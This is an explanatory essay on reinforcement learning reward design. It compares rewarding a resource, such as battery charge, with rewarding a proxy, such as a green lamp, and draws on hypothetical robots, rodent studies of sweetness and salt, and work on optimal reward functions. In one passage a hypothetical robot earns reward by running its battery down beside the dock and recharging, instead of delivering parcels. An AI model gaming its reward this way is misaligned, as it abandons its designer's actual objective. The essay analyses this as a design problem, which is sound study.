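# Rewarding a resource or rewarding a proxy for it: differences in agent design and what they mean for choosing goals

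## The parts of the question: resource, measurement, reward and goal

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, where reward is a number the learner receives after each action. Engineers train robots and software this way, and much animal learning seems to follow a similar pattern. The number has to come from a measurement, either of the resource itself or of a proxy for it. The resource is the quantity in the world or the body that the agent was designed or naturally selected to gain, such as charge in a battery or energy in body tissue. A proxy is a quantity that accompanies the resource in familiar conditions but may not in others, such as the sight of a charging dock or a sweet taste. Whether an agent that learns from the resource is a different kind of agent from one that learns from the proxy depends on which part of the agent one looks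 at.

### Two robots and one learning rule

Two identical delivery robots work on identical office floors. Each has a camera and a meter that records the energy flowing into its battery. They differ only in which instrument supplies the reward. The joule robot's reward is proportional to the energy that has just entered its battery, scaled so that one ordinary charge counts as 1. The lamp robot's reward is 1 when it arrives at a dock and its camera detects a green lamp there, and 0 otherwise. While the robots learn, the lamp is on the only working dock and each robot arrives with its battery equally low, so a robot charges at a dock if and only if it sees the lamp there.

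The reward function is the rule that turns a measurement into reward. A robot's policy maps situations to actions ("in the hall, turn left"). Its value function is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a situation. The robot gets no reward in the hall outside the charging room, but the hall can have a high value because the dock is only two moves away. Some robots also learn a world model, a representation of what leads to what, and can use it to compare routes before driving any of them. The designer's objective is the standard by which somebody judges the robot, perhaps the number of parcels it delivers in a week. It is separate from these components, and the reward function may not match it.

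One of the simplest ways to learn a value function is the temporal-difference update, which the robot applies after every move:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the robot has just left, s′ is the one it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The step size α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the error, which is the estimate the robot can make one step later (r plus the discounted value of s′) minus its estimate before the move, V(s). A positive error raises V(s) and a negative one lowers it.

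Suppose the route runs from the hall to the doorway of the charging room and then to the dock, where the trip ends and no further reward follows. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and let every value start at 0. On the first trip, the move from hall to doorway brings no reward and leads to a place with a value of 0, so V(hall) stays at 0. The move from doorway to dock brings r = 1, and V(doorway) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. On the second trip, V(hall) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225, and V(doorway) becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. After the third trip, the two values are 0.45 and 0.875. With more trips, they approach 0.9 and 1.

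Those figures are for the joule robot, but the lamp robot's are identical because its r is 1 on the same move and 0 on the other. If two robots start with the same values, make the same random choices and receive the same r at every step, their values stay equal however long training lasts. This holds whether the values are kept in a table or computed by a neural network with millions of weights, provided the camera and the meter feed both networks in the same way. At the end of training, the robots have the same values and the same policy, and differ only in the wire that carries r.

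Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) write in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning are "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", except that rewards must be bounded in size. They consider this a strength because one framework can cover bodily needs, electrical brain stimulation and addictive drugs, but also a weakness because it leaves open where reward functions come from.

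The robots match exactly only if the lamp and the charge always coincide. If the lamp ran on its own battery and the mains failed on one trip in ten, the joule robot's value for the doorway would hover around 0.9, while the lamp robot's would settle at 1. Both robots would still do the same arithmetic, but the joule robot would now have received some evidence that the lamp can be lit when the dock has no power.

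### Sensor, storage and learned goal

The two robots share a learning rule, so any difference between them must lie elsewhere, and the obvious place to look is the sensor. Strictly, both robots get their reward from an instrument, not directly from energy or a sign of energy. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) make the corresponding point about animals in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the learner's surroundings into an external environment and an internal one, the animal's own body, and observe that all of an animal's reward signals arise in the internal environment, using information from both. For example, the reward a monkey gets from a mechanical puzzle depends partly on the puzzle, and the reward it gets from food depends partly on how full it is.

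The two instruments still fail in different circumstances. Anyone with a green bulb can trigger the lamp robot's reward, but the joule robot gets a false reward only if its meter is faulty or has been tampered with. The rewards also differ in ordinary use. A full battery accepts no more charge, so the joule robot gets nothing for docking again, while the lamp robot is rewarded again because the lamp is still green.

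How a robot stores value can also matter. Both robots hold a number close to 1 for the doorway. This is a cached value, a number stored for a situation or action without a record of the outcome that produced it, so nothing in it refers to joules or green light. A robot that chooses using a world model predicts what docking will lead to and evaluates that outcome when it chooses. Psychologists call this goal-directed control. They test for it in animals by outcome devaluation, in which they make an outcome less wanted and check whether the animal takes the actions that lead to it less often, before any new experience of the result. What a cached value is attached to also matters. One robot may store its values by place ("the north doorway") and another by appearance ("a green light ahead"), and nobody could tell the two apart on the training floor.

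The fourth part of the question is the goal, meaning the state of the world that the trained robot steers towards. This goal results from training, and nobody writes it in directly. "Goal" can also mean the quantity that scores behaviour during training, which the reward function fixes, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Steering towards the lamp, the north end of the floor, a pair of metal contacts or a fuller battery would all have earned full reward while the robots were learning. Which of these goals a robot has acquired therefore can't be determined from the training record, only by changing the floor and watching what the robot does.

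### The lamp on a dead dock

Suppose a room off the south side of the hall has always had another dock, with no lamp and no power. Both robots tried it a few times early on, got nothing, and kept a value of 0 for its doorway. Then someone moves the lamp from the north dock to the south one. The north dock still works. Moving the lamp creates a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent learned in and those it now faces.

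If both robots store their values by place, they drive north in the morning, because each holds a value of about 1 for the north doorway and 0 for the south. The joule robot charges and receives r = 1, so its error is 1 − 1 = 0 and its value stays the same. The lamp robot also charges, but it finds no lamp, so r = 0 and its value for the north doorway falls to 0.5, then to 0.25 and 0.125 on later trips. Learning robots occasionally move at random to look for something better, and one of these moves eventually takes the lamp robot to the south dock, where r = 1 and the value of the south doorway rises to 0.5. After a few more visits it drives south nearly every time, and its battery runs flat. Each update correctly followed the reward, but together the updates led the robot away from a dock that was charging it.

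The pattern reverses for robots that store their values by appearance. On the first morning, the lamp robot and the joule robot both turn towards the green light and end up on the dead dock. The lamp robot has nothing to relearn, because it still receives the reward of 1 it expects. The joule robot receives 0, and its value for "green light ahead" halves with each visit, so it eventually stops driving to the lamp. But its value for an unlit dock is also 0, so it has to find out by a random move that the north dock still charges. This takes energy, and a robot that began the morning with a low battery may not have enough.

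On that first morning, where each robot goes depends on how it stores value. The reward function has no influence yet, because the robots' memories are identical until their rewards diverge. It affects only what they learn afterwards, so it has no effect if the designer switches learning off (sets α to 0) before putting the robots to work. A frozen joule robot whose values depend on appearances will keep driving to the dead dock until it can no longer move, just as a frozen lamp robot would, and an observer could not tell which of them had learned from energy.

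Planning robots are an exception if they have the reward function itself and not just an estimate learned from past rewards. If both robots see the electrician carry the lamp across the hall, each can revise its world model without driving anywhere. The lamp robot scores predicted outcomes by sightings of the lamp, so it goes south on its first trip. The joule robot scores them by predicted charge. If its model links charge to the north room, it stays north. If its model links charge to the lamp, it goes south, gets no charge, and may need only that one trip to correct the model.

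### Built-in and learned reward

Psychology has terms for the green light's different roles in the two robots. A primary reward is one that evolution (or, in a robot, the designer) has built into the learner. A secondary reward, such as money, has come to act as a reward because it predicts a primary one. The light is primary for the lamp robot and secondary for a joule robot whose values depend on appearances. When the joule robot sees the light, the light's high value enters the update through the term γV(s′) and raises the value of the situation before it, much as a reward would. In the worked example, the hall gained its value this way, although the robot never received a reward there. Ivan Pavlov found something similar in a dog that had learned to expect food after the sound of a metronome. He showed it a black square before the metronome, without food, and after ten such trials it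 salivated at the square alone.

When the primary reward is withheld, a secondary reward extinguishes, meaning it loses its power unless it is paired with the primary reward again. A primary reward needs no such pairing, so withholding it is one way to tell the two apart. The joule robot's falling values for the green light are a small example of extinction.

Singh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to curiosity and conclude that exploration is a primary reward. The psychologist Clark Hull's theory would make it a secondary one, because he traced all motivation to bodily needs and to whatever an animal has learned to associate with meeting them. But hungry rats will under some conditions explore unfamiliar ground instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. The opportunity to explore remains rewarding without fresh pairing with food, and children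 explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn any such association. The evidence from infants is perhaps stronger, since an adult animal that explores will sometimes find food, which renews the pairing even if no experimenter arranges it.

### Natural selection as the designer

Natural selection has no purposes, but it acts as the designer of animals' reward systems in one sense. Animals whose reward systems led them to leave more descendants passed those systems on, so over many generations the process resembles a search through possible reward functions, with reproductive fitness as the score. Fitness is therefore the designer's objective for an animal.

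Singh and colleagues built artificial versions of this search, as three of them had done in the 2009 paper, and found reward functions that produced more fitness than rewarding fitness directly. They describe a fast search nested inside a slow one. The slow search sets the reward function and can exploit only regularities that hold across the environments in which the animals live. The fast search takes place within a single life, where it sets the value function and can exploit any local regularity. Sweetness goes with energy in fruit in a great many places, so a sweet taste is a plausible primary reward. Which tree has ripe fruit this week varies too much to be built into the reward function, so each animal has to learn it.

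On this view, every primary reward is linked to fitness only indirectly. Singh and colleagues conclude in the 2010 paper that how directly rewarded behaviour is linked to evolutionary success varies along a continuum. They hold that extrinsic motivation, which is acting for a specific rewarding outcome such as food, differs only in degree from intrinsic motivation, which is acting because the activity is enjoyable in itself, although a sharp line is often drawn between the two. Sex is more directly connected to evolutionary success than childhood play is, but both only predict that success.

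Their simulations, which test many candidate reward functions in small grid worlds, illustrate this conclusion more than they establish it. The conclusion follows mostly from taking fitness as the only final standard, since anything else must then count as a predictor of fitness. That standard seems right for natural selection, where nothing else affects the score. For an artificial agent, somebody has to choose the standard, and a different choice can turn a resource into a proxy.

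The designer bought the robots to deliver parcels, and cares about charged batteries because a robot with a flat one can't deliver anything. So although energy looked like the real objective next to a green lamp, it is also a proxy when the objective is delivering parcels. Most resources are a means to something further, so it makes sense to call a quantity a resource or a proxy only relative to some objective. The distinction is still meaningful because, once the objective is fixed, we can test which of two quantities keeps tracking it when conditions change. A battery meter will track a robot's ability to keep working through many changes that make a lamp detector fail. But if the objective is delivering parcels, rewarding energy treats a means as an end, and this can go wrong even if nobody touches the lamp. The joule robot is rewarded for energy entering its battery, so it can collect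 plenty of reward by driving in circles beside the dock until its charge is low, recharging, and starting again.

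## What an animal's reward system measures

The joule robot has one meter, where energy enters its battery, but an animal has sensors at several points from mouth to blood. When an animal eats a ripe fig, taste cells on its tongue and palate respond while it is still chewing. Sensors in the small intestine respond when sugar reaches them, and others respond after the sugar has crossed into the portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver. The tissues get the energy later still. Any of these sensors could supply the animal's reward signal, so experimenters have tried to separate their effects, mostly by giving animals the taste without the nutrient or the nutrient without the taste.

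### Sweetness without food

Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy and passes through the body chemically unchanged. Rats still drink more of it than of water, and they will run mazes and press bars to get it. The psychologists Sheffield and Roby, who tested it as a reward in 1950, argued that sweetness must be a primary reward, because hungry rats kept working for saccharin even though it didn't nourish them. If sweetness were a secondary reward, the rats should have stopped.

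The rats may have wanted the water in the solution, but rats in a later experiment also ran down a runway for dry pellets of saccharin mixed with kaolin, a clay. After 250 trials, neither their running nor their eating showed any sign of extinction. Sweetness could still be a secondary reward, since laboratory rats eat ordinary food between sessions and any sweetness in it would renew the pairing with calories. But 250 trials is a long time for a secondary reward to last without that renewal.

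Preferring the taste can lead a rat to take in less energy. Valenstein reported in 1967 that rats with plenty to eat preferred a 3% glucose solution to a 0.25% saccharin solution. During 30 days of food restriction they preferred the saccharin instead, passing over sugar when they most needed it. This reversal doesn't happen in every such experiment, and the rats also drank a little glucose each day, which may have kept sweetness attractive.

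Taste readings arrive almost at once. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* (2023) reports recordings from a group of neurons that help suppress appetite in mice. The neurons became active in step with the mice's licks, about as strongly for sucralose, another sweetener without calories, as for glucose. Sucralose delivered straight into the stomach had no effect. In mice with a much reduced sense of taste, the response to drinking glucose was 0.6 standard deviations above baseline, compared with 3.8 in normal mice. So the tongue provides early evidence both for eating more and for stopping, and in both roles it responds to a sweetener much as it does to sugar.

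### Sugar that bypasses the tongue

An animal can also learn what to drink from nutrients it never tastes. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, credits Garvin Holman with what appears to be the first demonstration, in 1968. Holman let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and immediately afterwards infused a nutritive diet into their stomachs. The rats learned to prefer that flavour, although the drink contained no calories.

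Holman's rats could still taste sweetness, but the mice used by de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) could not, because they lacked TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to pass on a sweet signal. These mice still developed a robust preference for sucrose solutions, and drinking sucrose released dopamine in their ventral striatum. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that many neuroscientists believe carries the brain's version of the error term in the temporal-difference update, and the ventral striatum is one of the main areas that receive it. Scientific American reports that, in a control using sucralose, normal mice drank more sucralose than water during training and the mutants did not, so the mutants had no residual liking for sweetness.

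*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports a similar test, in which experimenters offered sweet-blind mice sucrose on one side and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two control groups afterwards showed preferences of 70% and 79% for the sucrose side. Sweet-blind mice that also lacked melanin concentrating hormone neurons showed no preference (50%).

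Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, traced a pathway that could produce a preference for sugar. They gave nine normal mice a choice between glucose and acesulfame K, a calorie-free sweetener, at concentrations chosen to be equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both bottles at similar rates. Their preference shifted within 24 hours, and by 48 hours they drank almost nothing but glucose. Mice without working sweet receptors made the same switch.

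The signal travels up the vagus nerve, which connects the gut and other organs to the brainstem. A ten-second pulse of glucose in the intestine activated 205 of the 4,803 vagal neurons that Tan and colleagues imaged, and cutting the nerve abolished the brainstem's response to glucose. They then silenced the brainstem neurons that respond to sugar. The six treated mice still chose both glucose and sweetener over water, but they never came to prefer glucose to the sweetener. In another experiment, they paired artificial activation of these neurons with a flavour that eight mice liked less than a sweeter one, and the mice's preference for the less sweet flavour rose from 18% to 61%. Sweetness seems to be enough to make a mouse drink, while the signal from the gut seems to determine which sweet drink it keeps returning to.

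This pathway doesn't measure energy either. Five mice chose between the sweetener and MDG, a glucose analogue that the body can't burn, and they switched to MDG much as the others had switched to glucose. The likely sensor is SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose across the gut wall and also accepts MDG. Fructose and mannose contain usable energy, but SGLT1 doesn't carry them. They activated fewer than a tenth of the glucose-responsive neurons, and neither sugar produced a preference. As a measure of energy, the gut sensor therefore errs in both directions. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (2022) reports that mice switch from sweetener to fat over the same 48 hours and also come to prefer fat to a sugar solution with equal calories, which a simple calorie counter would not explain.

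Energy does seem to count at a later stage. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2018) compared glucose with MDG directly in *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*. A pump put glucose into a mouse's stomach when it licked one flavour and, on alternate days, MDG when it licked another. Before training, six mice had a 43% preference for the flavour later paired with glucose. After four sessions with each flavour, the preference was 92%. With solutions of 8% instead of 12%, it rose only to 67%. Glucose infused into the portal vein also raised dopamine in the striatum, but MDG did not.

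The two sets of results are compatible because Tan and colleagues compared MDG with a sweetener, while Zhang and colleagues compared it with glucose. A sensor in the gut wall could make MDG more rewarding than sweetener, and a second sensor that depends on burning the sugar could make glucose more rewarding than MDG. It is less clear how much of this depends on the vagus nerve. *Learning of food preferences*, a 2021 review, lists several studies in which animals still learned to prefer glucose-paired flavours with the nerve cut below the diaphragm. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (2022) also found that the nerve as a whole responds to both sugars and sweeteners in the intestine, so activity in it is not by itself evidence of sugar.

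Recent work has strengthened the evidence linking the gut to dopamine. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, found that glucose in the intestine immediately activates the frontal cortex through SGLT1, the vagus nerve and dopamine. Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues (2026), in *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, argue that the vagal route governs the dopamine signal. A June 2026 review, *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors*, describes animals that worked to activate their own right-sided vagal neurons from the upper gut, which raised dopamine in the dorsal striatum. The left-sided neurons had no such effect. Nearly all of this evidence comes from rodents, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences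 in Children?* (October 2026) cautions that it doesn't establish what determines food choice in children.

Each sensor on the route is causally closer than the one before to the energy that the tissues will receive, and a substitute has to resemble glucose in more respects to trigger it. Saccharin triggers the sensor on the tongue, and MDG triggers both that sensor and SGLT1 but not the sensor in the portal vein. Even the portal sensor detects sugar that is still on its way to the tissues, and how much they take up depends on insulin. The more direct sensors are therefore also proxies for the energy an animal ends up with.

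### Reward as a predicted fall in drive

According to Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, food rewards an animal by reducing its drive, the distance between its body's present state and the set point that the body regulates towards. The decisive measurement would therefore come at the end of this route. The theory has difficulty explaining why saccharin rewards hungry rats without reducing any need. It also has difficulty explaining why food injected into a vein generally fails to reward an animal, even though it reduces the need. Food delivered to the stomach through a tube sometimes fails too.

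*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an earlier experiment that isolates the problem using water. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for a drink. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one, which delivered water into the mouth in one group and directly into the stomach in the other. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The group that received water in the mouth learned to peck the yellow key, then slowed down as their thirst eased. The group that received it in the stomach never learned to, although each peck delivered the same amount of water. Yet water in the stomach did quench thirst. When the experimenters split the water between the two routes in various proportions, the total amount alone determined when the animals stopped.

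Keramati and Gutkin keep Hull's idea but replace the actual fall in drive with a predicted one:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

Here H is the body's present state, D is the drive, and K̂ ("K-hat") is the gain the animal expects from taste and smell. The body changes by the true gain K, so the next state is H + K whatever the animal expected. An advantage of using K̂ is that reward can come as the animal eats, before digestion, which is consistent with dopamine neurons responding immediately to unexpected food.

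The model leaves the exact shape of D open, so this example uses squared distance, which is easy to work with. If the set point is 100 and the present state is 80, the drive is 20² = 400. A mouthful with K̂ = 10 is predicted to reduce the drive to 10² = 100, so the reward is 400 − 100 = 300. If the true gain is also 10, the animal is now at 90, and a second mouthful gives a reward of 100 − 0 = 100. A third, taken at the set point, gives 0 − 100 = −100, which is a punishment even though the food tastes the same as before.

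| Mouthful | State before | Estimate K̂ | True gain K | Reward | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, hungry animal | 80 | 10 | 10 | 300 | 90 |
| Food, at the set point | 100 | 10 | 10 | −100 | 110 |
| Saccharin, hungry animal | 80 | 10 | 0 | 300 | 80 |
| Food by tube, hungry animal | 80 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The bottom two rows are Keramati and Gutkin's reply to the objections. Saccharin is rewarding because its taste makes the animal overestimate its nourishment, and food that bypasses the mouth is unrewarding because the animal doesn't taste it. Saccharin also leaves the animal at 80, so each further mouthful earns another 300, whereas real food earns 400 in total before the animal has had enough. If nothing corrects the estimate, a substance that does nothing for the body becomes the better source of reward. This may partly explain why the food-restricted rats chose saccharin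 over sugar.

When K̂ is accurate, the formula has an attractive property that the joule robot's reward function lacks. Add up the rewards along any path, discounting each step by γ. Every state after the first appears twice in the sum, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next, and the terms combine to give

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D(H₀) − (1 − γ)[D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + …]

The starting drive D(H₀) is fixed, so if γ is below 1, collecting the most reward is the same as keeping the discounted drive as low as possible. A robot with this reward function could not increase its total reward by running its battery down beside the dock and then recharging. Falling from 100 to 80 would give a reward of −400 and recharging would give +400. Because the loss comes first, the discounted total is negative. With γ = 1, the total depends only on where the path starts and ends, so near-starvation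 followed by a feast scores the same as steady eating.

Discounting also helps with another old objection to Hull, that animals act before they have any deficit to reduce. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Warming up from a normal temperature increases drive by itself, but it makes the later fall below normal smaller, so a learner that adds up discounted rewards over the following hours will acquire the response. The learning rule also accounts for secondary rewards, which Hull's theory struggled to explain.

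The formula also predicts that the reward from the same drink should switch between positive and negative as the animal's needs change, and dopamine responses follow this pattern. Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, gave mice single drops of water or salt solution while recording from their dopamine neurons. When the mice were short of water, water raised the neurons' activity, while strong salt solution raised it briefly and then pushed it below baseline. When the same mice were short of salt, the responses reversed, and water, which dilutes the body's sodium, suppressed activity. They reversed again when the experimenters resumed restricting water. A homeostatic model with separate set points for water and sodium reproduced these results qualitatively.

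Keramati and Gutkin's reply on food that bypasses the mouth works better for water than for sugar. Holman's rats learned from the diet in their stomachs, and sweet-blind mice were not indifferent to sucrose, neither of which should happen if the estimate K̂ came from the mouth alone. One could defend the model by counting the gut as another sense that contributes to K̂, which seems reasonable given the vagal evidence. But the more senses K̂ can draw on, the harder it is for a feeding experiment to count against the formula.

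Keramati and Gutkin make a similar concession to explain overeating. For very palatable foods, they add a term T to the reward that doesn't depend on the body's state. With T = 150 in the worked example, a mouthful at the set point earns −100 + 150 = 50, so the animal takes it. The next would earn 100 − 400 + 150 = −150, so the animal stops at 110, above its set point. The extra term fits the observation that animals eat palatable food beyond their needs, but it implies that some of the reward in a taste has nothing to do with drive reduction.

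### A salt that tastes like sodium

Sodium hunger is a useful test because sodium and lithium salts taste alike. A rat with enough sodium avoids concentrated salt water, but one that a diuretic has depleted of sodium drinks it eagerly. The taste fibres that respond to sodium also respond to lithium, though not to potassium. In the units of the worked example, a mouthful of lithium chloride has K̂ = 10 and a sodium gain of 0. A depleted rat with a sodium level of 80 gets a reward of 300 from it, the same as from sodium, but its level stays at 80.

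Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, 2023) fitted a homeostatic model to an experiment by Fortin and Roitman, in which sodium-depleted rats could drink from two bottles for ten minutes. For the 14 rats offered sodium chloride and potassium chloride, potassium chloride made up about a tenth of what they drank. The 15 rats offered sodium chloride and lithium chloride drank about the same amount of each. Depleted rats also had a strong dopamine response to the sodium and lithium salts and none to the potassium salt.

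The simulated rats behaved like the real ones. Duriez and colleagues had tuned the model to match the potassium result only, so the lithium result was in one sense a test of it. It was not a severe test, because they had given sodium and lithium the same initial K̂ on the grounds that inexperienced rats can't tell them apart. The more interesting part of the model is what happens to the estimate afterwards. With each drink, it moves towards the true gain:

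K̂ ← K̂ + ε(K − K̂)

The step size ε plays the same role as α in the robots' value update. When only sodium and potassium were available, K̂ for the salty taste approached the true value of a lick of sodium. With sodium and lithium, it settled at about half that value. The simulated rats drank the two equally often, and both salts share one estimate, so the estimate averaged a gain of K with a gain of 0. These rats also took longer to reach their set point and drank more before reaching it.

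Suppose instead that lithium is the only salt available, and let ε = 0.5. The estimate falls from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5, while the state stays at 80, so the reward for each mouthful drops from 300 to 175 and then to about 94. In the fitted model, simulated rats with only lithium had mostly stopped drinking it within 25 minutes, and drank it no more often than others drank potassium. Duriez and colleagues offer this as a prediction for future experiments. Testing it would need care, because lithium chloride makes rats ill, and a rat might stop drinking because it had learned that the solution made it sick, not that the solution lacked sodium.

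In this model, a slow measurement (the change in the body's sodium) trains a fast one (the taste). Something similar happened in the flavour experiments with living animals, where Zhang and colleagues' mice learned to seek an initially neutral flavour because of what reached their stomachs afterwards. When the experimenters swapped the pairings, preference for the flavour now paired with glucose rose from 8% to 58% after four training sessions with each flavour, and to 78% after six. The mice could therefore revise their response to a taste when its consequences changed, though the old association took several days to overcome.

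Saccharin suggests that this has limits. If animals revised the value of sweetness as the model revises that of the salty taste, their estimate should have fallen towards zero well before the 250th pellet. Either part of the value is fixed from birth, or other sweet foods kept the estimate up. Duriez and colleagues cite a study that points towards learning, because a taste evoked dopamine in mice only after they had associated it with nutrition. It is still unclear how much of the value of sweetness an animal can unlearn.

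The slow measurement doesn't always control when an animal stops, either. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita, 2022) models an experiment in which sodium-depleted mice received salt water directly into the stomach before a ten-minute drinking test. They then drank about as much salt water as untreated mice. Mice with a strong salty taste in their mouths during the test drank less. In the model, the constant taste leads the animal to expect sodium whatever it does, so drinking has little advantage over doing nothing. This differs from the result with water, where only the total mattered, whatever the route. The sensor that ends a bout of drinking may therefore vary from one need to another.

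### A cue that nothing corrects

An animal can correct a measurement only if it has a second one that gives a different result, and animals don't have a second measurement for every cue they rely on. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Female jewel beetles are large, shiny and brown, with small pits on their wing cases, and the bottles were shiny and brown, with small bumps that reflected light in a similar way. The males held on to the bottles even when ants attacked.

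Ecologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a cue that used to lead animals to a good choice leads them to a harmful one after a rapid change in the habitat. A large, shiny, brown, dimpled object was presumably a reliable sign of a female until people began to throw bottles from cars. The beetle's response is probably innate, with little or no learning from reward involved, but the proxy fails in the same way as sweetness does when a rat drinks saccharin. The rat's body detects that it is still short of energy, whereas a male beetle has no organ that could detect that it has left no offspring. Any correction has to come from selection over many generations, unless the bottles disappear first.

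## Why rewarding a proxy can beat rewarding the resource

Animals may rely on proxies only because they haven't evolved a better sensor, but work on artificial agents suggests another reason. Even when a simulated agent has a perfect sensor for its designer's objective, it may do better on that objective if part of its reward comes from something else.

### The optimal reward problem

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, took the search for reward functions that Singh and colleagues had run in 2009 and applied it to engineering, with a human designer in place of natural selection. The search starts with an agent, the environments it might face and the designer's objective. The searcher puts each candidate reward function into a fresh copy of the agent, lets the copy live out its life, and scores that life by the objective. The optimal reward function is the one with the best average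 score:

r* = arg max over r ∈ R of E[F(h)], with M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

R is the set of candidate reward functions, and M is an environment drawn from the distribution P. A(r) is the agent when it learns or plans with reward function r. h is the full history of what the agent observes and does in M, and F(h) is the objective's value for that history.

The objective F applies to the whole history, while r affects the history only through the agent's behaviour. An agent that could always find the best behaviour for its reward would do best with F itself as the reward. A weaker agent will fall short of this in some particular way, and a different reward may bring it closer. Suppose the joule robot can plan only one move ahead. From the hall, no single move leads to any charge, so it picks a direction at random. If its reward also rose with the brightness of the green lamp, each move towards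 the dock would look better than the alternatives, and the robot would go straight there.

By definition, r* is the best-scoring candidate reward function, so if the candidates include the objective, r* scores at least as well as the objective. Experiments are needed to find out whether some other candidate scores strictly better than the objective, and by how much.

### A bird that can't see the worm

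*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) reports such experiments with a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid. The three rows are dead-end corridors separated by walls, with a worm at the far end of one. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's objective is the number of worms eaten.

In the first experiment, the bird sees the whole grid, including the worm. It learns a world model by counting what has followed each action, and uses the model to plan a fixed number of moves ahead. If the worm is further away than that, a bird rewarded only for eating finds that every action scores 0, so it wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore tried rewards of the form

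r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this situation. The second term is 0 for an action it took one step ago, 0.5 for one it took two steps ago and 0.9 after ten steps, so a positive β₂ rewards the bird for trying what it has neglected. Neglected actions have no value to the designer, but they tend to lead to worms, which makes them a proxy.

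For each planning depth, the experimenters searched for the best pair of weights and compared it with a reward only for eating. The extra term did not help at a depth of 0, where the bird ignores all rewards and moves at random, or at a depth of 8, where it can plan its way to any worm. At intermediate depths it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two moves further ahead.

In the second experiment, the worm is hidden until the bird is standing on it. This bird can plan ahead without limit, but it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal. The last column of the table is the rate multiplied by the length of a run.

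| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Reward for eating only | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent, which remembers where it has looked | – | – | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird with the designer's objective as its reward did about 700 times worse than chance. Until the bird finds a worm, its world model predicts no food, so it wanders. Suppose it then eats a worm at the end of the top corridor. The model now gives that spot some chance of holding a worm, so the bird keeps going back. But the new worm is in one of the other corridors, and it stays there until the bird eats it. After 100 visits, the estimated chance of a worm in the top corridor may have fallen to 1 in 100, but this is still higher than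 the estimate of 0 for the other two. Singh and colleagues found that such birds ate an average of 1.09 worms in lives of 10,000 steps, as one would expect of a bird that eats once and then gets stuck. A bird that moves at random can't get stuck this way because it never acts on its model.

The best reward outweighs the faulty model's false prediction without correcting the model. It makes each return to the same corridor less rewarding than a visit to a neglected one, which may be why it weights neglected actions nearly seven times as heavily as eating. The bird has to keep exploring for its whole life. Potential-based shaping, which adds reward without changing the best policy, couldn't produce that behaviour.

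Theory puts no limit on how bad a model a reward function can make up for. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, prove this by construction. Let C(o, a) be any set of scores that would lead the agent to behave well if it simply took the highest-scoring action a after each observation o. Let T be its world model, however wrong, and set

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′|o, a) max C(o′, a′)

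where the sum runs over the possible next observations o′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. The subtracted term is exactly what the agent will add back when it plans with T, so it ends up with the scores C. The catch is that a designer who can write down C already knows what the agent should do after every observation, and the reward function is then a policy in disguise. The reward for neglected actions is more useful in practice because it requires no knowledge of where the worms are.

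### Not enough time to learn

Some agents could learn the best behaviour from the objective alone if they lived long enough. Q-learning, a relative of the temporal-difference update, stores a value for each action in each situation and converges on the best policy for its reward with unlimited experience. But the objective covers the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning.

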